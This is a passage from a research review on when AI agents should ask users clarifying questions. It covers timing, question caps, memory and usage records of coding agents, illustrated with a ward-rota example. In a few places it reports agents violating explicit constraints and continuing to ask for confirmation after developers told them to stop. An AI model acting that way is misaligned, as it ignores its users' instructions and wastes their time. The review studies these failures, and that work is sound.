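Clarifying the goal early was almost as good as stating it in the request, but by 70% of the way through the task, clarifying it made no difference. Gulati and colleagues conclude that missing inputs are worth supplying until about halfway, partly because agents can find some of them by exploring. But the advantage at 30% and 50% is 0.36 against 0.33, or about one case in 28. The result for goals is stronger, though the drop between 10% and 30% is only from 14 cases to nine. Constraints made no difference on these tasks even when agents had them from the start, so the timing of clarification couldn't matter.

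The evidence on context, the category closest to domain knowledge, is too limited to use. The early benefit in the table comes from a single case. The code-repair tasks add 12 cases, but from only four tasks. On these, agents did better without the context (0.75) than with it from the start (0.67), presumably by chance.

According to the paper's abstract, any clarification after the midpoint is worse than none, but the paper's code-repair results contradict this. Agents that learned the goal after 90% of the work succeeded in 71% of cases, compared with 46% for agents that never learned it. Late information about inputs and constraints also helped. Some of these tasks took only one action, so all five messages arrived at the same time, which may have hidden some of the harm from delay. Even so, a rota agent that realises late that it is missing information should probably still ask.

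Gulati and colleagues also ran 300 sessions of office tasks in which agents could ask questions themselves. The prompt warned them that critical information might be missing. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. These rates depend heavily on the set-up, since the same three models asked in 87%, 79% and 32% of runs, respectively, on LHAW's office tasks. The results also predate the models that now do well on HiL-Bench.

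Asking everything at the start isn't enough, because an agent often can't see what is missing until it has looked through the files, as Claude's results on HiL-Bench without the database showed. The manager may also answer better with a draft to look at. A rota agent could first ask what the manager most wants from the rota, then read the old rotas, and then show the manager one finished week before doing the other three. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gives some support for checking at that stage. In its tests, coding agents worked through a series of requests that built on each other. When somebody corrected a mistake before the next request, the work was as reliable as if the agent had never made it. By later requests, the agent had already built on the mistake.

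### Seventy-six people describe pictures

Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, measured how better questions affected the time real people spent. The researchers, mostly at MIT and Dartmouth College, trained an eight-billion-parameter model to ask what someone wants in a picture. A language model split detailed descriptions of photographs into separate details, hid between one and 15 from each description, and rewrote the rest as an ordinary request. A simulated user with the full description answered questions from the model being trained but volunteered nothing. That model then wrote its own description and was rewarded according to the share of the hidden details it included.

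Some simulated users ran out of patience. If the model could ask B questions, the chance that the user would stop after b answers or fewer was

P(stops by b) = (b/B)^1.5

If the agent can ask up to ten questions, the user has a 35% chance of stopping by the fifth answer and gives about 6.5 answers on average.

When the model could ask one question per hidden detail and the user was patient, training raised the share of details it recovered from 28% to 78%. With no questions allowed, the trained and untrained models both recovered about 14%, so the gain came from asking rather than better guessing. With impatient users, the trained model recovered 69%, and a version trained on impatient users did no better (66%). When the trained models could choose when to stop, they generally asked fewer questions and recovered 7 to 13 points less, so they had learned less about when to stop than about what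 to ask.

The researchers then recorded a plan for a study before collecting data (preregistration) and ran 456 sessions with 76 people. In each session, a person looked at a picture, wrote a request for an image like it, and answered up to 15 questions, stopping whenever they liked. Each person used the trained model for three pictures and the untrained model for three others.

| Average per session | Untrained model | Trained model |
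|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Time in seconds | 534 | 440 |
| Words of dialogue | 195 | 267 |
| Gain in similarity to the full description | 0.018 | 0.035 |
| Gain in similarity of the image to the original | 0.009 | 0.016 |

With the trained model, people answered 43% fewer questions, finished 18% sooner and got a closer match. The gains in similarity were small on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, and the researchers acknowledge that a higher score may not make people more satisfied. The model's questions were also about 21 words longer and drew answers about 17 words longer, so people read and wrote more in total despite answering fewer questions.

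Describing a picture takes little specialist knowledge, and everyone in the study had the picture in front of them when they answered. The study is therefore good evidence that asking questions well can save time when both sides already understand the subject. A ward manager planning next month's rota, by contrast, has no finished copy to consult, and the agent may not know which features of a rota matter.

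None of these experiments timed practising experts while they answered an agent's questions about their own work. *From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release* (Yang and Wang, 2026) does test an agent on specialist work, turning written engineering briefs into problems for software that works out where a part needs material. Asking questions corrected all of the main model's remaining errors, but the answers came from stored reference facts, not from an engineer. The agent also asked many questions about briefs that already stated everything, which took up no one's time because the answers were stored.

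### Caps and prices

The simplest way to protect someone's time is a fixed cap on messages. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) tested caps of one, two and three messages on eight models in customer-service tasks with simulated users. They counted each message as one unit of attention, plus up to one more if it was hard to read and up to one more if it was avoidable, as judged by a language model.

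| Cap | Cut in attention cost | Points of task score lost | Share of the gain from asking that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| One message | 73% | 7.1 | 49% |
| Two messages | 52% | 4.0 | 71% |
| Three messages | 36% | 2.8 | 80% |

Zhang and colleagues emphasise that the capped agents kept 86% to 94% of their total score. The last column shows the effect of a cap better, because the agents earned much of their total score without asking anything. Telling agents to ask sparingly, with no cap, cut the cost by only 16%.

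The attention cost reflects how tiring a conversation seems to people, though it doesn't measure time. Two annotators compared pairs of conversations with equal numbers of questions. When they had a clear preference, they picked the conversation with the higher attention cost as more tiring 75% of the time. Question length predicted their choice only 57% of the time, barely better than chance. Pointless questions seem to bother people more than long ones, at least when they are reading somebody else's conversation.

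The best limit on questions depends on the model. On telecoms tasks with no limit, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per task and gained 5.5 points, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. Zhang and colleagues found that the three most efficient models did best with two or three messages and the others with one, given how the researchers chose to weigh score against attention.

The right number of questions also depends on the task. In *Clarify-Then-Search* (2026), which tests clarification before a web search, a second question helped every model but a third helped only some. Deng and colleagues found that a cap of two questions didn't improve success in their customer-service tests. Higher caps raised it from about 15% to over 21% before it levelled off or fell. *Asking What Matters* also reports a plateau in software repair, where a smaller share of questions could be answered as their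 number grew. A ward's first rota probably justifies more questions than its twelfth, so a cap that shrinks each month would make more sense than a constant one.

Instead of capping the number of questions, a developer can let the agent ask whenever it expects the value of the answer to exceed a set threshold. This is closer to what decision theory recommends, but it relies on the agent's own estimates. Zhang and colleagues tried a version in which the agent listed possible readings of the request and asked only if it expected the answer to make one of them sufficiently more likely. Under the same caps, three GPT models with this filter asked about as many questions as without it, but the questions were less valuable and the agents scored 4.5 points lower. Among questions that passed the filter, the agents' estimates did not correlate with the judge's ratings of value. Like a reward for information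 gain, the filter selected questions that were expected to make the agent more certain of the user's wishes, whether or not that would improve the result. Another way of estimating value might work better.

A penalty can also apply to message length. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) allows ten questions and penalizes messages longer than 100 words from the agent or 50 from the user. This discourages an agent from packing many questions into one message to get around the cap.

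### Bundled questions and stated assumptions

Bundling some questions is sensible. If the manager spends most of the ten minutes getting back to other work, answering three questions in one message might take 11 minutes instead of 30. In Zhang and colleagues' shopping tasks, agents limited to one message obtained an average of 1.7 of the shopper's roughly seven unstated requirements, compared with 2.1 for agents with no limit. Both figures are low, so the agents' main problem there was the requirements they never asked about. LHAW counts compound questions as a fault, and they were the most common fault it found. A rota agent that bundles its questions also can't use the first answer to choose the second question.

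An agent can avoid interrupting the expert by writing down its assumptions for them to correct. *Solver Agent* (2026) describes a system for theoretical physics that must record how it interprets a problem before deriving anything. Later steps refer back to the assumptions they rely on, so a researcher who rejects one can trace what else has to change. Similarly, a rota agent that assumes requests matter more than an even spread of nights could mark every shift that depends on that assumption. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people who were shown an agent's assumptions disagreed with some of them, and several wanted to edit the list and have the agent change its work to match. However, the list can't include choices that the system made without identifying them, as *Solver Agent* acknowledges.

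The expert also has to read the list and check the draft, and answering questions can make people check less carefully. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people judged an assistant's advice on everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock that could be in place within a week. Half first answered two questions about their preferences. Two of the three recommendations each person saw broke a stated requirement. People who had answered questions spent 55 seconds reviewing the advice, compared with 81 seconds for those who hadn't, and accepted 52% of the faulty recommendations unchanged, compared with 39%. They accepted 60% when the fault was in a part of the decision they had answered a question about, and 43% when it was elsewhere.

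The researchers planted the faults, so the questions could not have prevented them. If real users behaved the same way, an agent's questions would have to prevent a quarter of its faulty drafts just to keep the number that get through from rising. A good question about newly qualified nurses could easily do that for the pairing rule. If the agent asked about some other aspect of nights, the manager might feel that it understood nights and be less likely to spot the two new nurses on Tuesday.

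### Keeping the answers

A question is more likely to be worth asking if the agent can store the answer and reuse it in later tasks. In the earlier example, an informed agent's question took ten minutes of the manager's time and prevented 8.6 minutes of loss on average, so asking wasn't worthwhile for a single rota. If the answer stayed true for a year and the agent would otherwise have made the same guess every month, the question would save 12 × 8.6 − 10 minutes, or about an hour and a half. The saving would be smaller if the manager corrected the first bad rota and the agent learned from that.

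Zhang and colleagues tested a simple form of memory. The agent checked each question against a record of everything the user had said and its tools had found, then dropped or rewrote unnecessary questions before asking them. This reduced demands on the user's attention by a further 13% under the same caps, with little loss of score. It removed 20% of the questions that the judge rated least valuable but only 5% of the best ones. The same check without a memory removed good and bad questions alike. But the record lasted for only one session, so the experiment doesn't test whether answers remain useful from month to month.

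The memory also caused a new mistake. In the shopping tasks, agents sometimes treated options listed on a product page as the shopper's known preferences and so didn't ask about them. When the researchers required the agent to give a grounded reason for blocking each question, three models recovered most of the missing answers and scored 5.2 points higher. A rota agent could make the same error by filing a national guideline as one of the ward's own rules. Storing each rule with its source, date and the manager's reason would help the agent decide when to ask again.

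## Who supplies the domain knowledge when people use agents at work?

In most of the experiments so far, a simulated user had every answer the task required. People at work may not, and records of how they use agents give some idea of how much that matters. The largest records come from Anthropic and cover Claude Code, its coding agent, which reads and edits files and runs commands for a user.

### Four hundred thousand sessions

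Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude read each transcript and rated the user's expertise at the task on a five-point scale from novice to expert, based on how precisely the user gave directions, what they asked Claude to check, and whether they tended to correct Claude or be corrected by it.

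The rating measures a person's expertise in the specific task, so a senior engineer asking their first question about the programming language Rust counts as a beginner. An accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if they can tell Claude exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce.

Claude also listed the meaningful decisions in each session and judged who had made them. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what would count as finished, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change.

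To measure success, Claude judged whether users had achieved what they set out to do. A "verified" success also required at least one piece of concrete evidence in the transcript, such as passing tests, committed code or the user's explicit confirmation.

| Share of sessions | Novice | Intermediate to expert |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
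| At least partial success after running into trouble | 60% | 80–81% |

Most of the gain came between novice and intermediate, so a working grasp of the subject helped nearly as much as mastery. Novices were also more likely to give up. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 19% of novices' sessions failed without producing any code, compared with 5–7% of everyone else's.

A software background mattered much less. In sessions that changed code, people with software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time and people in other occupations 29%. The rates of at least partial success were 89% and 88%.

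### When the principal doesn't know either

The ward manager in the earlier examples knew the pairing rule and only had to remember it. Suppose instead that the manager started on Monday. The agent asks whether any nurses should be kept apart at night, and the manager, who has never heard of the rule, says no. The agent asked the right question and got an honest answer, but it still has to learn the rule from old rotas or from somebody who has worked there longer.

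Many novices using Claude Code may be in a similar position. If questions could fully replace domain knowledge, Claude could have got whatever it needed by asking each user, and the user's expertise would have made little difference. But a user who lacks an accountant's knowledge of the reconciliation rules can't state them, however good the question is.

The gap doesn't prove that novices lacked the answers, because Claude may not have asked for them. An experiment could separate these explanations by randomly varying how much Claude asks. If more questions helped novices catch up, they must have known things that Claude hadn't asked about. If the gap stayed the same when the questions were good, the missing knowledge would have to come from a source other than the novices.

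A coding background had only a small effect, which suggests that the agent can supply domain knowledge its users lack. Claude can program, so its users don't have to, and it made most of the execution decisions itself instead of asking about them. A user's ignorance seems to do less harm when the agent has the missing knowledge, so a better-informed agent might help a novice more than one that asks more questions. Anthropic similarly suggests that if expertise comes to matter less, models may be starting to supply the judgement that users now bring.

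However, occupation only roughly indicates coding skill. Claude inferred occupation from the transcript, and could do so in only about 70% of sessions. A lawyer who chooses to use a coding agent probably knows more about programming than most lawyers.

### Other reasons experts might do better

Experts may choose tasks that are easier for Claude. To allow for this, Anthropic compared sessions with the same kind of work, subject, estimated value and month, and separated people with software jobs from everyone else, but the gap remained. Matched tasks can still differ in difficulty, though, and the listed controls don't include experience with Claude Code. Someone who has used it for months may have learned to give precise directions and to avoid tasks it does badly.

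A more serious problem is that Claude judged expertise and success from the same transcript. Asking for tests can make a user look more expert, and a passing test also counts as hard evidence of success. Suppose Claude fully achieved the goal in 60% of sessions, whatever the user's expertise. If half of the more expert users' successes left hard evidence, but only a quarter of the novices' did, the verified rates would be 30% and 15%. That is about the gap Anthropic found, even though both groups in this example got what they wanted equally often.

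This can't explain the whole pattern, because novices also did worse on the looser measure, which requires no tests or commits. Their sessions fell short of even partial success 23% of the time, compared with 8–9% for intermediate users and above. The looser measure could still favour people who state their goals clearly, since Claude can more easily tell whether those goals were met. Another signal may work in the opposite direction, because users who correct Claude look more expert but have more opportunity to correct it when it is making mistakes.

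Anthropic also couldn't see what happened after a session ended, including whether anyone used the code. If novices are more easily satisfied, the true gap could be larger than the measured one. For example, a new manager might accept a rota that puts two newly qualified nurses together, and the session would look like a success in the transcript.

In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), an experiment with 59 computer science students, coding agents masked differences in the students' background skill and initially produced useful code. But the students understood that code less well, which made it harder for them to extend. A small difference between occupations at the end of a session could therefore grow later.

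The evidence that expertise helps is fairly good, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. It is even less clear from the records how much of the benefit came from users being able to answer Claude's questions, because many experts would have put the important information in their first request.

### How often Claude Code asks

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that, in a sample of 500,000 sessions, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often as the user's goal became more complex. This rate rose faster than the rate at which users interrupted it.

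Accounts of the study differ on what Claude's questions on the most complex tasks were "twice as often" as. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* compares them with Claude's questions on the simplest tasks. A summary of the findings that Kostov reposted in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* compares them with human interruptions on the most complex tasks.

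Both versions are right, because Anthropic made both comparisons. The main text of its report has the one with simple tasks. For the other, Cosmic AI's *What Anthropic's Agent Autonomy Research Means for Your Content Operations* (2026) gives the figures: on the most complex goals, Claude asked in 16.4% of turns and people interrupted in 7.1%. (A turn is the work Claude does between one message from the user and the next.)

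Anthropic also had Claude identify common reasons for these stops and interruptions:

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or tell it technical details it lacked | 32% |
| To find out test results or other details of a problem | 21% | Claude was stuck, slow or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
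| To request passwords or other access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only about one in eight of Claude's stops was mainly to clarify a vague or incomplete request. Claude most often stopped to offer a choice of approaches, which it had to come up with from its own knowledge. A novice can pick an approach without being able to name any, but choosing well may take knowledge the novice doesn't have. If Claude explains the consequences of each option, it supplies domain knowledge as well as asking for a decision.

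Users most often interrupted Claude to give it context or a correction that it needed and hadn't obtained by asking. This was the reason for nearly a third of interruptions, and in these cases the user had to know enough to see that something was wrong.

None of these figures measures whether Claude's questions were useful. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. It also notes that the rate may be affected by features such as Plan Mode, in which Claude presents a plan before starting work. A turn on a complex task may also involve far more decisions than a turn on a simple one, so Claude could ask twice as often per turn on complex tasks but less often per decision.

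A case study in *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) shows that counting questions can be misleading. Claude Code asked 35 structured questions while helping someone speed up low-level code, and 24 of them included an option to accept the current state or stop. Every large improvement came after the human asked a question that sent the agent to look somewhere new or rejected a limit the agent had claimed, and none came after a message that supplied missing information. In this one project, the human contributed knowledge of where to look, which the agent could hardly have obtained by asking about the requirements.

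### Users correct agents more often than agents ask

Independent records give a less favourable picture of how often Claude Code asks for clarification. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share their logs. Claude Code asked for clarification in about 3% of turns, while users interrupted it in 3.5% to 5.2%. Users objected to its work or corrected it after about 46% of prompts.

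Baumann and colleagues were surprised that Claude stopped so much less often than in Anthropic's data. Part of the difference may come from how they counted. Their example of a clarification uses Claude Code's built-in tool for multiple-choice questions, and if they counted only uses of that tool, they missed any questions Claude asked in ordinary text. They also studied different developers and tasks. The 16.4% figure applies only to the most complex goals.

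The most common type of user in these sessions was what Baumann and colleagues call an "expert nitpicker", someone who keeps the same goal but meticulously corrects how the agent pursues it. Like the head nurses at Yamanashi, these users supplied much of their knowledge by objecting to drafts. They may have thought of many of these corrections only after seeing the code, so an earlier question might not have helped. The records probably make the agents look more successful than they were, because sessions in which the developer abandoned the work often weren't logged.

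Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, used GPT-5.4 to search 20,574 sessions, some of them from SWE-chat, and identified 16,118 breakdowns that had led a developer to correct the agent or push back. In 27% of these, the agent had misread what the developer wanted, and 44% of those misreadings began with a request that left out something important. In one case, a single question could have kept the agent from taking "pagination" to mean a page that keeps loading as the reader scrolls, when the developer wanted separate pages.

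These cases make up only about 12% of all the breakdowns. In a larger group, about 28%, the agent violated an explicit constraint, and GPT-5.4 labeled the cause as a failure to follow a clear instruction. More questions would not have helped there, because the agent already had the information. Some developers had told their agents to stop asking for confirmation, and the agents kept asking. The percentages are approximate, since GPT-5.4's cause labels agreed with the experts' only 72% of the time.

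Only 9% of breakdowns had an outcome visible in the logs. Of those, the agent corrected 91% after the developer objected and 3% on its own. Tang and colleagues could count only mistakes that somebody noticed and mentioned, so their figures would miss any that a novice didn't recognise.

### Other developers and other fields

Records from other AI developers also show people supplying what agents lack. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports on agents that the company's own researchers used. Over six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. An intervention could be a correction or a change of direction, so the figure doesn't show how often the agent lacked domain knowledge.

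*Atria Dawn* (2026) gives more detail about what people contributed. Its developers reviewed 769 task records from 56 people who used agents while building an AI model. People made the final choice in 93.4% of decisions about goals or scope. For 588 tasks, participants recalled the most serious difficulty and how they got past it. In 35.2% of these tasks, a person added context or clarified the requirements, and in another 34.7%, a person diagnosed the problem or changed the method. Agents recovered on their own in 23%, and people took over the work in only 0.7%.

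These participants were building an AI system themselves, so they probably had the knowledge their agents needed. The results don't show how the same agents would have done with someone who couldn't diagnose the problem. But clarifying the requirements was only about half of what these participants contributed. Working out what had gone wrong was just as important, and a user can know what they want without being able to do that.

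Evidence from outside software is much scarcer. Software accounted for nearly half of the agent actions that Anthropic sampled from its public API, the service other companies use to build on its models. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) covers chatbot conversations on a wider range of subjects. The odds of clarification after a misunderstanding were about 2.6 times as high when people were learning about finance, and about 0.75 times as high in simple searches for information. This fits the idea that conversations are harder when a person is new to a subject, but it doesn't show whether clarifying questions led to better results.

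The user's knowledge may matter more in other fields than in programming. Anthropic points out that people can run code to see whether it works, whereas checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take considerable effort, and sometimes the same expertise as doing the work. A novice programmer at least sees an error message when a program crashes, but nothing warns a new ward manager who approves a rota with two newly qualified nurses on the same night.
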